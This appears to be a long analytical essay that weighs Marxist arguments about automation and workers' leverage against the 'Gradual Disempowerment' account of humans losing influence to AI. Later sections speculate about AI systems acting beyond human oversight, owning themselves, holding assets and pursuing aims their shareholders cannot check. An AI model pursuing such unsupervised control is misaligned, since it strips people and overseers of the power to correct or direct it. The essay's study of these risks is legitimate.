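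Frase's rentism has the same technology as his communism but different laws. A company owns the pattern for each object, and anyone who wants a cup of Earl Grey tea from the replicator has to pay for a license. Frase doesn't think this would still be capitalism, which he defines by the use of wage labor to produce goods for sale, but it would be just as unequal as capitalism. It would also work badly, because people would need money for the licenses, and the jobs Frase can think of, in design, advertising, law and security, could be automated too. The owners as a class might gain from a tax that gave their customers money to spend, but each owner would prefer that the others pay it.

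People in a rentist society still matter as customers, though no longer as workers. Frase is not sure how long that would last, since owners with replicators hardly need anyone's money. He suggests they might want it to pay for licenses they don't hold, or they might simply enjoy having power over others. The New Statesman quotes the book as saying that for many powerful people such power is "its own reward". A rich household might then keep human servants as a mark of status, but those servants would have very little leverage if they went on strike.

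Frase expects exterminism, a word he borrows from the historian E. P. Thompson, if hierarchy survives and resources run short. Under capitalism, owners and workers have opposed interests but depend on each other. In the union song "Solidarity Forever", workers sing that no wheel can turn without their brain and muscle, but robots would make that false. The rich would then face a large, poor population that produced nothing for them and might one day seize their property. They could buy off the poor, but with energy and food scarce they would have to consume less themselves, and Frase thinks concessions invite further demands, as employers found at the height of the welfare state. They could retreat behind walls, drones and private guards, but the danger would remain. The last possibility Frase considers is genocide of the poor, who by then have become, in his words, "merely a danger and an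 inconvenience".

Scarcity matters less to this argument than the table suggests. It means owners give up more by sharing, but owners in a rentist society would also fear losing their property, and that fear might lead them to violence even amid plenty. The loss of mutual dependence matters more. The closest thing to historical evidence for it is probably Erik Olin Wright's contrast between settlers in North America, who wanted land, and settlers in South Africa, who came to want labor as well. One objection to Frase is that being able to do without people is not a motive for killing them, so his argument also needs the fear of expropriation.

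Jedediah Purdy, in a review excerpted in e-flux Conversations' *Four possible futures*, thinks exterminism has in a sense already begun, and points to the Black populations of declining industrial cities from Oakland to Bridgeport. Those cities were abandoned, which is far from extermination, but Frase's exterminism doesn't require a campaign to kill people. In an interview with Karlin, *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, he says that superfluous people might die through "malign neglect", from resource wars, disasters and untreated disease.

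### Capital without people

In Frase's worst future, a human elite is still in charge. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff are less confident that humans would stay in charge in *Inhuman Power* (2019). The title comes from Marx, who wrote in 1844 that an "inhuman power" ruled over everything. He was describing workers who had lost control of what they made, how they made it and how they related to one another. *Inhuman Power* presents AI as the culmination of this process and calls it "the power of autonomous capital".

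Dyer-Witheford and colleagues' main idea is that AI could become part of what Marx called the "general conditions of production", the technologies and institutions on which businesses of every kind rely in a given period. Under merchant capitalism these were roads, canals and sailing ships, and under industrial capitalism they were railways, the telegraph and later electric power. In a 2019 interview, DigiLabour's *Dyer-Witheford: AI Capitalism*, Nick Dyer-Witheford says that firms such as Google, Amazon and Alibaba want to make their own warehouses efficient and also hope to sell other businesses AI services, largely through the cloud, that those businesses cannot operate without.

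Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020) quotes the book under review as saying that AI still depends largely on data from masses of people online, but that its developers are seeking "unprecedented independence from labour" for capital. If they succeed, a worker's position in production will be worth less. A welding robot substitutes for welders, but a firm that can rent perception and reasoning as it now buys electricity can look for a substitute for almost anyone, and so can its competitors. Even the people who build the systems, from data scientists to the low-paid workers who clean the data, may be helping to eliminate their own jobs.

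The comparison with railways raises a problem for this argument, because railways were general infrastructure and gave railwaymen and coal miners more leverage than almost any workers before them. A small group that could switch off the AI every business relied on might have even more. The argument's pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on AI also taking over the running and repair of the infrastructure.

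Writers on the left connect capital's falling need for workers with Marx's idea of a surplus population, meaning people whose labor capital does not currently need. Marx called this surplus "relative" because it exceeds the number of workers employers want, regardless of the food supply. Firms produce it by spending a growing share of their money on machines rather than wages. It includes mill hands laid off in a slump who expect to return in the next boom, villagers who would move to the city for a job, and casual laborers with irregular work at very low pay. Marx also called these people a reserve army because employers could still use all of them.

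*Inhuman Power* drops the qualifier "currently". In the medium term, Dyer-Witheford expects a larger surplus population and more precarious jobs, possibly arriving as a "slow tsunami" rather than a sudden crash. In the long term, if AGI arrives, the book argues that the whole species could become surplus, "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital". That would include the owners, so the argument no longer divides people neatly by class.

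Dyer-Witheford and colleagues disagree with two groups on the left. They call the first minimizers and cite as an example Astra Taylor's essay *The Automation Charade* (2018), which emphasizes the human labor hidden behind supposedly automatic systems. Richard Kirk makes a similar case about the people who rate and correct the output of AI models, whose work companies reorganize and devalue "under the illusion of automation". Dyer-Witheford and colleagues agree that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers. But they object that automatic systems may not always need hidden workers, especially when the firms employing those workers are trying to make them unnecessary. Dyer-Witheford conceded in 2019 that the minimizers were largely right for the moment.

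The other group, the maximizers, includes Srnicek, Williams, Mason and Bastani. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors accuse them of remembering Marx's enthusiasm for productive machinery but forgetting his account of machinery as domination. They also criticize autonomist Marxists, who emphasize workers' capacity to act independently of capital, for hoping that workers can turn digital networks to their own purposes. Dyer-Witheford admits he helped spread that hope, but he changed his mind as Google, Amazon and Facebook consolidated their control of data and mobile communication.

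### Can there be profit without workers?

Many Marxists would reply that capital cannot do without labor, because only human labor creates surplus value. In Marx's theory, machines and materials pass their own cost on to the product and add nothing more. Workers add more value than they are paid, and profit comes from the difference.

Suppose firms spend $80 on machines and materials for every $20 they spend on wages, and workers add $40 of new value. The surplus is $20 on an outlay of $100, so the rate of profit is 20 percent. If the firms automate until they spend $95 on machines and materials and $5 on wages, and workers still add twice what they are paid, the surplus falls to $5 and the rate of profit to 5 percent. With no workers, there would be no surplus value. Marx knew of forces that slow this decline, such as cheaper machinery and longer hours, but none of them helps once nobody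 is employed.

Liu uses this to cast doubt on the workless future imagined by Bastani and by Srnicek and Williams. Discussing an earlier paper by Kjøsen, Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* states the orthodox position that even sophisticated robots are "dead labour", the product of past work, and that only living workers generate surplus value.

In *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), Ian Wright (not the sociologist Erik Olin Wright) tests the theory with a harder case, in which a company replaces a taxi driver hidden in a box with a robot that drives identically and costs exactly as much. The passengers notice nothing and the company's profit stays the same, so the robot seems to produce the surplus that the driver used to produce. Wright rejects the usual Marxist answers. He argues that saying value is by definition a relation between people only repeats the theory. Saying that only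 people can strike explains why production sometimes stops, but machines also stop when they break down.

His own answer is that Marx was explaining changes in profit over time. Suppose one taxi company uses robots and its rival keeps human drivers. When people start ordering restaurant meals at home, the human drivers notice and begin delivering food, while the robots go on driving taxis. People in any trade can find new ways of working, which the machines Wright had in mind could not do. He accepts that machines might become as adaptable as people, in which case they could also create surplus value and might eventually surpass people. So this defense of Marx holds only while machines are less adaptable than people, which AI developers are trying to change.

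Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objects that Wright has misread Marx, who didn't base value on any special creative power in human beings and even mocked the idea that labor had a "supernatural creative power". If value is instead a social form that human labor takes in a market economy, machines can't produce it however creative they are, and their creativity doesn't refute the theory. But an economy without value in this sense might still provide its owners with food, houses and armies. Frase's rentism is such an economy. The objection would then show that capitalism had ended, but that would be little help to workers if the new rulers didn't need them either.

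*Inhuman Power* argues that a machine might meet Marx's own conditions for producing surplus value. Bozkurt (2023), in a review also titled *Inhuman Power*, explains that the traits Marx thought distinctive of human labor, such as imagination, adaptability and the ability to learn, could become traits of AGI. That alone would not make AGI a source of surplus value. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the book, the machine would also have to occupy a worker's social position. It would have to be able to sell its labor power as a legal person and have a reason to do so, such as needing to buy electricity and computing power. It would then be a proletarian, and capitalism could continue with no human workers.

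The reply shows that Marx's theory contains no proof that the worker must be human, but it is much less convincing as a prediction. It is hard to see why a company would grant legal personhood to a machine it could own. A machine that remained property would be closer to a draft animal, which Marx counted as equipment.

Even if Marx was right that profit comes only from workers' labor, this might not stop firms from replacing them. Automation would lower profits for capital as a whole, but individual firms decide whether to automate. The first firm to do so gains because it can still sell at a price set by its slower rivals. If every firm follows the same reasoning, profits may fall only after the workers have lost their jobs.

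### The misery of not being exploited

In *Economic Philosophy* (1962), the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson granted that capitalist exploitation makes people miserable, but called this "nothing compared to the misery of not being exploited at all". She was thinking of underemployed people in Southeast Asia and the Caribbean. Robinson rejected Marx's theory of value but admired him in other ways. *Joan Robinson on Karl Marx* (Alves, 2022) takes its subtitle from her judgment that his "sense of reality is far stronger".

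Robinson was writing about poverty, but her remark also applies to power. Exploited dockers have a wage and the power to stop the port, and they lose both if nobody will hire them. The left has long wanted to abolish wage labor, which has also been one of the main sources of workers' strength.

Srnicek and Williams could answer that Robinson compares only exploitation and unemployment. A person who owns a share of the machines, or has a secure right to what the machines produce, is neither exploited nor destitute. They could add that unemployment is miserable because it leaves people excluded from property, which a job relieves only in part. This seems to me to describe the left's goal correctly, but people still have to reach it while somebody else owns the machines.

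The order of events matters because a basic income would help strikers only before full automation. In the port example from the previous section, it would let the dockers hold out for longer. At 95 percent automation, they might then manage the 120-day strike that was far beyond their strike fund, but at full automation a longer strike would achieve nothing. Srnicek and Williams are therefore right that a basic income can strengthen workers during the transition, but it gives them no lasting substitute for the strike.

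Dyer-Witheford is harsher, calling AI plus a basic income a recipe for an "entirely disempowered proletariat", which would still have to buy what it needed from vastly more powerful companies. The criticism applies better to Srnicek and Williams than to Bastani, who prefers free public services to cash. But those services, like a basic income, depend on a government's continued willingness to provide them.

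Frase agrees that ownership has to change. He told Karlin that his communist future requires material abundance to become "the common property of humanity", and that new technology alone will not bring this about. He is less definite about when ownership must change or who would change it, and Szetela complains that the book spends little time on the struggles that might lead to its better futures.

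Ownership could still change after work ends. Voters might tax or nationalize the machines, or rebels might seize them, and neither method requires a strike. Both would be harder for people who had already lost their wages and faced an automated police force. The safer course is to win a claim on the machines while employers still need workers, though workers have rarely won such a claim in well over a century of strikes.

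Claiming a share of capital early would not settle the matter either. If every citizen obtained shares in the automated port while the dockers could still close it, those shares would pay only as long as courts enforced them. A government that no longer relied on its citizens for taxes or soldiers would have less reason to make sure the courts did so.

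## Whether gradual disempowerment generalizes the labor argument

A government's reliance on taxpayers and soldiers looks much like a port owner's reliance on dockers. Kulveit and colleagues mention strikes and unions only briefly, and they do not present their account as an addition to the left's argument. But a socialist could restate it in five steps.

1. Workers have power over employers because employers need their work.
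2. Taxpayers, soldiers, officials and the people who carry a culture have power for the same reason, because states and cultures need them.
3. AI can replace people in all of these roles.
4. When an institution can replace people, they lose the power that its need gave them.
5. Workers' loss of leverage is therefore one case of a wider loss.

The first premise is too simple. Dockers can influence the port's owner only if they can refuse to work, and usually only if they refuse together. Extending the argument to taxpayers or judges means extending this condition too, and asking what they could refuse to do and whom the refusal would hurt. The fourth premise leaves room for power from other sources, such as the threat of revolt. Most of the difficulty is in the phrase "for the same reason" in the second premise.

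### Taxpayers

Most governments depend on taxes on what people earn and spend, so they gain when their citizens are healthy, skilled and working. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems produced most of a country's output, they would also account for much of its tax revenue, and the government would have less reason to cultivate human skill. They also point out that democratic states rely on most people paying taxes voluntarily rather than under constant coercion.

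*Gradual Disempowerment* cites the historical sociologist Charles Tilly for the idea that rulers' reliance on their subjects made states more inclusive. Tilly's own account puts more emphasis on coercion. His *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* compares European states to protection rackets. Rulers wanted money and men for their wars and took both by force where they could. Where people resisted hard enough, rulers won their cooperation by granting guaranteed rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. His essay *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* opens in April 1793, with revolutionary France at war with six powers and calling for a larger military effort after a serious defeat. France's new rulers needed ordinary people for the war, but they also had good reason to fear them, since revolutionaries had guillotined the king three months earlier.

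Tilly describes a sequence in which rulers demand something, people refuse it, and the two sides bargain. Kulveit and colleagues' one-sentence summary leaves out the refusal. Including it brings their case closer to the left's, because a village that hides its grain from the tax collector acts much like dockers on strike.

Most wage earners today can't hide their income from the government, because their employers deduct income tax before paying them, and tax strikes are rare. A modern government depends on its taxpayers mostly as the port's owner depends on healthy dockers. It has a reason to maintain them, but this gives them little say in how it does so. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would still depend on those companies. If they could threaten to leave or stop investing, they would gain some of the power that taxpayers had lost, at least as long as people controlled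 them.

### Oil money

Some governments need little tax from their citizens because they live on rents, meaning income from owning a resource, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as their main illustration of what happens when a state needs its people less. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the concept to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who noticed that such a government can afford both to bribe pressure groups and to coerce dissidents. Later writers reversed the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation".

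Researchers have debated this claim for a quarter of a century. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were markedly more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exporters of other minerals showed a similar pattern, but exporters of other commodities did not. He found at least limited support for three explanations. The first, and the only one about governments that can do without taxpayers, is that low taxes and patronage may dampen demands for democracy. The other two are that oil money may pay for stronger security forces and that oil may bring growth without the social changes that usually favor democratic government.

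In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that oil states might differ from other countries in lasting ways unrelated to oil. They compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no systematic resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, oil made no clear difference to whether countries became democratic. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries producing at least $100 of oil per person a year. With the threshold raised to $500, the gap was fivefold. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the profits. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. A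 wave of nationalizations, which peaked between 1973 and 1976, then transferred those profits to governments.

Andersen and Ross's finding is the most useful one in the dispute for Kulveit and colleagues. Several of the same countries pumped oil before and after the nationalizations, but afterward their governments could spend more without anyone's approval. However, Andersen and Ross get their result with a break in any year from 1982 to 1990, so the timing is imprecise and other changes in those years may have contributed.

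In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Smith and Waldner are more skeptical, arguing that the curse, if it exists, occurs overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, while Latin American producers became democratic and oil may even have helped some new democracies last. *The Intelligence Curse* uses the resource curse as its leading historical example but gives little indication of this disagreement.

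Even if Ross is right that oil helps dictatorships last longer, people in rich countries would have to fear something different from AI, which is the decay of a democracy. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, but they still needed people as soldiers, clerks and workers in every other industry. Oil removes only one kind of dependence on people. A pessimist can say that losing every kind would be far worse, and an optimist can say that democracy has already survived a mild version, but evidence from the oil states can't prove either claim.

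Mitchell argued that oil weakened democracy by bypassing workers who could have stopped the flow of energy. If that was what mattered in producing countries, oil should have held back democracy there well before their governments captured the profits. But Andersen and Ross found that between 1940 and 1980 oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. Their finding supports the rentier account of producing countries, but it doesn't test Mitchell's argument about places like Britain, where coal miners lost leverage.

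Mitchell's history would have supported the extension reading better than the rentier account does. In his history, citizens lose power because workers do, so political power derives from labor's leverage. In the rentier account, citizens matter because they pay taxes, whether or not they could ever have stopped production.

### Soldiers, officials and judges

Governments also need people who will use force on their behalf, and Kulveit and colleagues think this restrains them in two ways. If a government does too much harm to the population it recruits from, its own forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both restraints, and might let a state stop a protest before it started.

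A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd is withholding labor, much as a striker does. This kind of leverage is much older than wage labor. Drago and Laine borrow an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by MacInnes and co-authors. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated the battlefield. When ironworking later made it possible to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

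Even partial automation could make it easier for a government to suppress a crowd. Suppose clearing a city square takes 5,000 conscripts, some of whom may recognize their neighbors and refuse to act. If 50 drone operators could do it instead, the president could choose 50 loyal people and pay them lavishly. Each operator would have far more leverage than any conscript, but this would not make the crowd safer.

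Courts and government offices are a harder case. People have to apply even the strictest laws, and Kulveit and colleagues count their discretion in doing so among the things that tie states to human values. They worry that if AI systems drafted statutes, interpreted them and decided cases, the law would become too complicated for people to use without AI.

A clerk can help an applicant by accepting a benefits form two days late, without threatening anybody. Clerks have this influence because they make the decisions, and a harsher clerk can use it to turn the applicant away. For decades, registrars in the American South used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Coal miners are a comparable case in the labor tradition, since they decided for themselves where to cut and fought to keep that independence. But the miners were protecting themselves, whereas an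 applicant has to hope for a sympathetic clerk.

The third premise is also weaker for judges than for dockers, because courts face less competitive pressure to automate. A port that keeps its dockers may lose customers to one that automates, but a country with slow human judges will not soon lose citizens to a neighbor with faster artificial ones. Its legislature can also require that judges be human. Kulveit and colleagues answer that states compete too, which is convincing for weapons but less so for family courts.

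The better answer in "Gradual Disempowerment" is that AI could take over politicians' work while people still hold the offices. Politicians may come to ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that he expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He thinks voters will feel better represented in the short run.

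### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of beliefs, practices and stories that compete to spread. Until now, all of these have needed people to remember and repeat them. Recipes and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that had them. The damage from harmful ideas was limited because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. But if AI systems write, select and pass on ideas, an idea could spread without any human believers.

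The paper's early example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text went into the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the same persona in other companies' systems.

In this account, culture depends on people, but they do not win concessions from an idea by refusing to believe it or from a language by refusing to speak it. Culture's dependence is like a parasite's dependence on its host, which limits how much harm the parasite can do but gives the host no power over it. Some people do have leverage over culture. Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the studios' use of AI, but they had that leverage as employees, whom the first premise already covers. The paper's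 worry about culture is therefore a new one for the left rather than another case of an old one, and "need" means something somewhat different in the second premise than in the first.

### Why rulers built schools

Kulveit and colleagues describe universal public education as a necessary response to the state's dependence on its citizens. They cite *Education or Indoctrination?*, a 2022 article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, which gives a much less comforting explanation.

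Paglayan notes that most children in Europe and Latin America were already in primary school before their countries became democratic. She argues that mass violence against the state frightened elites who had balked at the cost of schools, and that they then backed schooling to teach children to obey. She compared enrollment in 40 countries from 1828 to 2015. In nondemocracies, about 20 percent of children were in primary school when a civil war broke out. Within 20 years, the war had raised that figure by 11 percentage points relative to countries without one. She found no such effect for banking crises.

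Her closest study is of Chile, where rebels from the mining province of Atacama fought the government in 1859. In the two years before the war, President Manuel Montt had mentioned primary schools to Congress only briefly and with satisfaction. A month after the fighting ended, he told Congress that its most urgent task was to create a system of common schools. Congress passed a law to do so in 1860, after failing to pass one in 1843 and 1849.

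The government then expanded schooling most in Atacama. It did much less in neighboring Coquimbo, where it had beaten the rebels easily. Coquimbo had the same copper and silver, so a need for better-trained miners does not explain the difference. A wish to please the rebels does not explain it either, because they had wanted the Church kept out of state affairs and the schools taught a Catholic curriculum.

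Prussia, whose schools other countries copied, had similar aims. Econlib's *Obedience School*, a review of Paglayan's later book on the subject, quotes her account of a king who feared that educated peasants would leave for the cities. His advisers devised a separate curriculum for rural schools that would teach children nothing that could help them get a city job. A ruler who mainly wanted productive taxpayers would hardly have done this.

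Paglayan concedes that the countries with civil wars were changing in other ways that she could not fully measure. She also accepts that fear was not the only motive, since industrial plans drove schooling in the Soviet Union in the 1930s and in East Asia in the 1950s, and rivalry between states contributed in nineteenth-century Europe. The United States fits her account less well. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the campaign for public schools began, and that the Civil War did not lead to the kind of school-building that followed internal conflicts elsewhere.

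Overall, the article supports a social-control explanation. It helps Kulveit and colleagues' argument only if "dependence" includes a ruler's need to avoid being overthrown. Their prediction might still hold under that definition, because a government that could stop a revolt with surveillance and drones would have one less reason to pay teachers. But a school that taught peasants to accept their lot is poor evidence that the state served them.

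South Korea and Taiwan, which the paper also mentions, are better examples. Their dictatorships invested in education, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped bring about democracy two generations later. If so, people benefited because they used their schooling in ways their rulers had not intended.

### Slaves and serfs

Slavery is the obvious objection to Duvenaud's remark to Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Planters in the Americas could not have produced their sugar and cotton without enslaved people, whose lives were about as bad as lives can be. In the Caribbean, planters worked many of them to death and bought others from the slave ships. They needed enslaved workers as a group but could replace any one of them, so only the price of a replacement protected each person.

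The need for workers can even make them less free. A landlord who is short of workers can offer them more or stop them from leaving. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, English landlords tried to hold wages down by law, with little lasting success, and serfdom there faded. In much of eastern Europe, lords tied peasants to the land more tightly over the following centuries.

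The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labor and plentiful land helped produce serfdom in Russia. A few years later, the Marxist historian Robert Brenner argued that a shortage of people led to opposite results in eastern and western Europe largely because western peasants had stronger communities with which to resist their lords.

These cases refute the simple form of the first premise, but they fit the corrected one, in which people must also be able to refuse. During the American Civil War, enslaved people left the plantations in large numbers for the Union lines, and about 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army. W. E. B. Du Bois called this a general strike in *Black Reconstruction* (1935). The South had needed their work just as much in 1860, but they had no friendly army nearby to join then.

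Duvenaud's claim also doesn't explain why industrial states treated people better than farming states that needed them at least as much. Drago and Laine, drawing partly on the historian Ian Morris, argue that almost all farming societies were rigidly hierarchical, while industrial states did best with educated workers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs to work. An overseer can see whether someone is cutting cane but not whether an engineer is thinking. On this account, industrial states treated people better because they needed work that is hard to obtain by force.

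If that is right, the order in which AI replaces people matters a lot. Drago and Laine expect robotics to lag behind software. Employers might then stop needing engineers while still needing people to lift, clean and carry, the kind of work the powerful have most often managed to force others to do.

### Rights without work

Retired people, young children and many disabled people do no paid work, yet in most rich countries they have legal rights and public support. If power came only from being needed, they should have lost both. One reply is that workers protect them. Almost every worker has parents and expects to grow old, so a government that abolished pensions would face opposition from workers as well as pensioners. This explains the pensioners' position well enough, but it offers no reassurance about a future in which nobody works, because everyone would then be in that position with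 no workers to protect them.

Some people have also won rights with little help from labor leverage. In 1977 disabled protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed the rules needed to enforce a law against discrimination. Officials did not need the occupiers' labor, but they had to consider how it would look to drag disabled people out of the building, and Congress had already passed the law they were being asked to enforce. A gradual-disempowerment account has to explain why pressure of this kind would stop working.

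Duvenaud's explanation is that jobless people would be too good at protesting. Governments tolerate road blockades, he argues, because most people have jobs and can't spend every day blocking roads. If 30 or 40 percent of the population could protest full time, the state would have to crack down or collapse, and it would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. On this account, people lose their freedom because they can still disrupt things. Their jobs had protected them indirectly, by giving the government a reason to hold back. The crackdown would also require police willing to carry it out, or machines that can, so the argument about soldiers has to be right as well.

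### What the wider argument adds and leaves out

The extension reading is therefore roughly half right about mechanism. Soldiers have had leverage much like that of workers, and so have taxpayers when they could refuse to pay. Officials' discretion is a different kind of influence, and culture's reliance on people involves no leverage at all. Someone who accepted everything the left says about strikes could still learn something from the paper about the state and culture that the theory of labor leverage alone does not imply.

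The paper also adds an account of how losses spread from one system to another. Socialists will already be familiar with the idea that rich companies buy political influence, which the paper illustrates with the tobacco industry's long campaign to sway policy and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues' less familiar claim is that repairing one system can weaken another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but economic leverage shifts from citizens to the state. Regulating AI's effects on culture would likewise give officials more control over what people read and hear. Giving voters more direct power would guard against such officials, but would leave the state more exposed to whatever AI had done to voters' beliefs.

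Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment leaves out exploitation. They judge institutions by how far those institutions satisfy what people want, which gives a baker no special grounds for complaint when an employer keeps part of the value the baker's work adds. They can count the end of the baker's wage as a loss, but they can't say that anything was wrong with the wage. Their account doesn't contradict the idea of exploitation, so a socialist could add it without changing the rest.

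The absence of organized struggle is more serious, because rulers' need for people cannot by itself explain why some of those they needed did so much better than others. Tilly's taxpayers and Brenner's peasants got concessions by resisting, and Paglayan's rebels frightened their government into building schools the rebels had not asked for. An account that leaves out struggle also does little to explain how people would organize once they no longer shared an employer. Duvenaud compares people living on a fixed basic income to baby birds cheeping for the same food, though he grants that they might instead join together to demand more for everyone.

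The measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose have the same omission. They would track human influence through labor's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, among other things. These would show how much people still do and how much of the law they can understand. They would not show what a union organizer would also want to know, which is how many people would have to refuse to do their jobs before a port, a tax office or an army stopped working.

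## Whether AI is property of the powerful or a power of its own

When an automated port takes power away from dockers, the left expects the port's owner to gain it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI might concentrate power among a small group of people, which they say is the usual worry. But they add that people might in effect hand much of their power to the AI systems themselves, because the systems would do too much work, too quickly, for anyone to oversee. Class theory does not provide for this possibility. They suggest that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves".

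Power that ends up with owners would support the extension reading, and power that ends up with AI systems would support the displacement reading.

### Capital, labor or neither

Economists usually divide a country's income between labor, which receives wages, and capital, which receives profits, interest and rent. In the United States, labor's share has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from both.

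Kulveit explains why in a later essay of his own, *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). A tractor makes a farmer more productive, but it makes few decisions and can't learn a new job. A farmhand can make decisions and learn, but nobody can own a farmhand or quickly make a thousand more. Advanced AI might be as easy to multiply as tractors and still decide and learn as a farmhand does. Kulveit leaves open whether people would own it like ordinary capital or more as slaveholders owned slaves, or whether it would own itself.

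The comparison with slavery is useful because it shows that legal ownership does not guarantee obedience. Planters listed enslaved people among their assets, but those people had aims of their own, and many escaped when the Union army came near. If an AI system also had aims of its own, its legal owner might have less control over it than over a tractor.

The political theorist Jodi Dean sees no need for a third category. In *AI is Capital* (2026), she argues that someone chatting with Anthropic's Claude is talking to capital. AI systems learn from text that billions of people produced and that a few companies treat as a private resource. She therefore regards local campaigns against data centers as class struggle. She cites the journalist Karen Hao's figure that such campaigns stalled more than $100 billion worth of data centers in 2025, and reasons that scarcer computing power makes AI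 more expensive compared with workers. In *Speaking to capital*, Dean adds that opposing capital has long been a founding premise of left politics and that AI should not change this.

Dean's claim combines two ideas, either of which could be true without the other. One is that a class of billionaires owns AI and uses it against workers. The other is that capital is "an acephalous process of accumulation", a process with no head. This second idea is a version of impersonal compulsion, and it would not be new for such a process to be beyond human control. But owners have always lived very well off it, and it is unclear whether they still would once it could run without them.

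*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further than Kulveit and colleagues in treating AI as a power of its own. It argues that some AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and that regulators keep mistaking AI for a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure. It doesn't claim that these systems are conscious or deserve to count as persons. The paper counts something as an actor if others must arrange their behavior around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. An automated system that leads a bank to freeze a customer's account meets this test, but markets don't, because nobody can trace a decision to "the market" as they can to a particular organization.

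But the answer to this test depends on who applies it. The customer can't get around the fraud detection system, while the bank can adjust it or buy another, so most of the power the customer faces is the bank's. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that organizations rebuild their procedures around such systems until removing them becomes very disruptive. That is probably true, but a car company still controls its assembly line even though it can't easily remove it.

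Something can be both an actor and somebody's property. A corporation can sign contracts, sue its rivals and outlive its founders, yet it has owners. So even if *The Digital Gorilla* is right that AI is a fourth actor, Dean could still be right that it is capital.

### Where the lost wages go

Suppose a country has a national income of 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. AI then takes over most jobs, and total wages fall to 10. The table shows three things that might happen to the 50 that workers no longer receive.

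| | Wages | Income of human owners | Income of AI systems | Who decides how to use the lost 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 0 | Workers |
| Obedient AI with human owners | 10 | 90 | 0 | Owners |
| AI-run firms with passive shareholders | 10 | 90, on paper | 0 | Mostly AI managers |
| AI that holds assets itself | 10 | 40 | 50 | AI systems |

If AI is obedient, its owners receive the whole 50. If a tenth of the population owns four fifths of the capital and does no paid work, its income rises from 32 to 72, while everyone else's falls from 68 to 28. IPPR's *Owning the Future* observes that a growing capital share would not matter for inequality if capital were broadly owned. In this example, most of the 50 would then return to former workers as dividends.

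This case fits the extension reading because the gains go to owners even if every machine works as it should. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick similarly argues that AI could gradually corrode liberal democracy just by working as intended and further concentrating capital.

In a country where AI runs the firms, the income figures are the same, but the shareholders no longer decide what the firms do. The firms might pay out 10 of the 50 and spend the other 40 on chips, power stations and more AI. Fast-growing companies already reinvest most of their profits, often with their shareholders' approval, so reinvestment becomes a problem only when the shareholders want the 40 paid out and can't get it.

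If shareholders couldn't get a firm to pay out the money, there would be two likely reasons. Any firm that paid it out might lose its customers to firms that reinvested, which would put shareholders under the same competitive pressure that Marxists have long described. That would support the view that gradual-disempowerment accounts extend anticapitalist critique. Or the AI managers might be pursuing aims unrelated to profit, in projects that no shareholder understood well enough to challenge, which would support the view that these accounts displace it. Both problems could occur in the same firm.

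Displacement is the natural reading if AI systems hold the 50 themselves. But the human owners still have their original 40, so workers bear all of the first loss. The owners' share shrinks later, if AI systems save more or invest better than they do. For some time, workers and owners would have different reasons to care about the change.

AI's share of the economy would not always distinguish these cases. It is about 50 percent in all three if it measures the value of the work AI does. If it measures the income AI systems receive, it is 50 percent when they hold assets and zero otherwise, even in a country where AI managers make nearly every decision. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, which would be a better guide to who is in control.

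These numbers are shares of an economy that might grow. If AI made the country ten times richer, a tenth of its income would equal the whole country's income before. Workers could then be better paid than ever and still suffer relative disempowerment, with almost no influence over what the economy produced.

### What happened to the landowners

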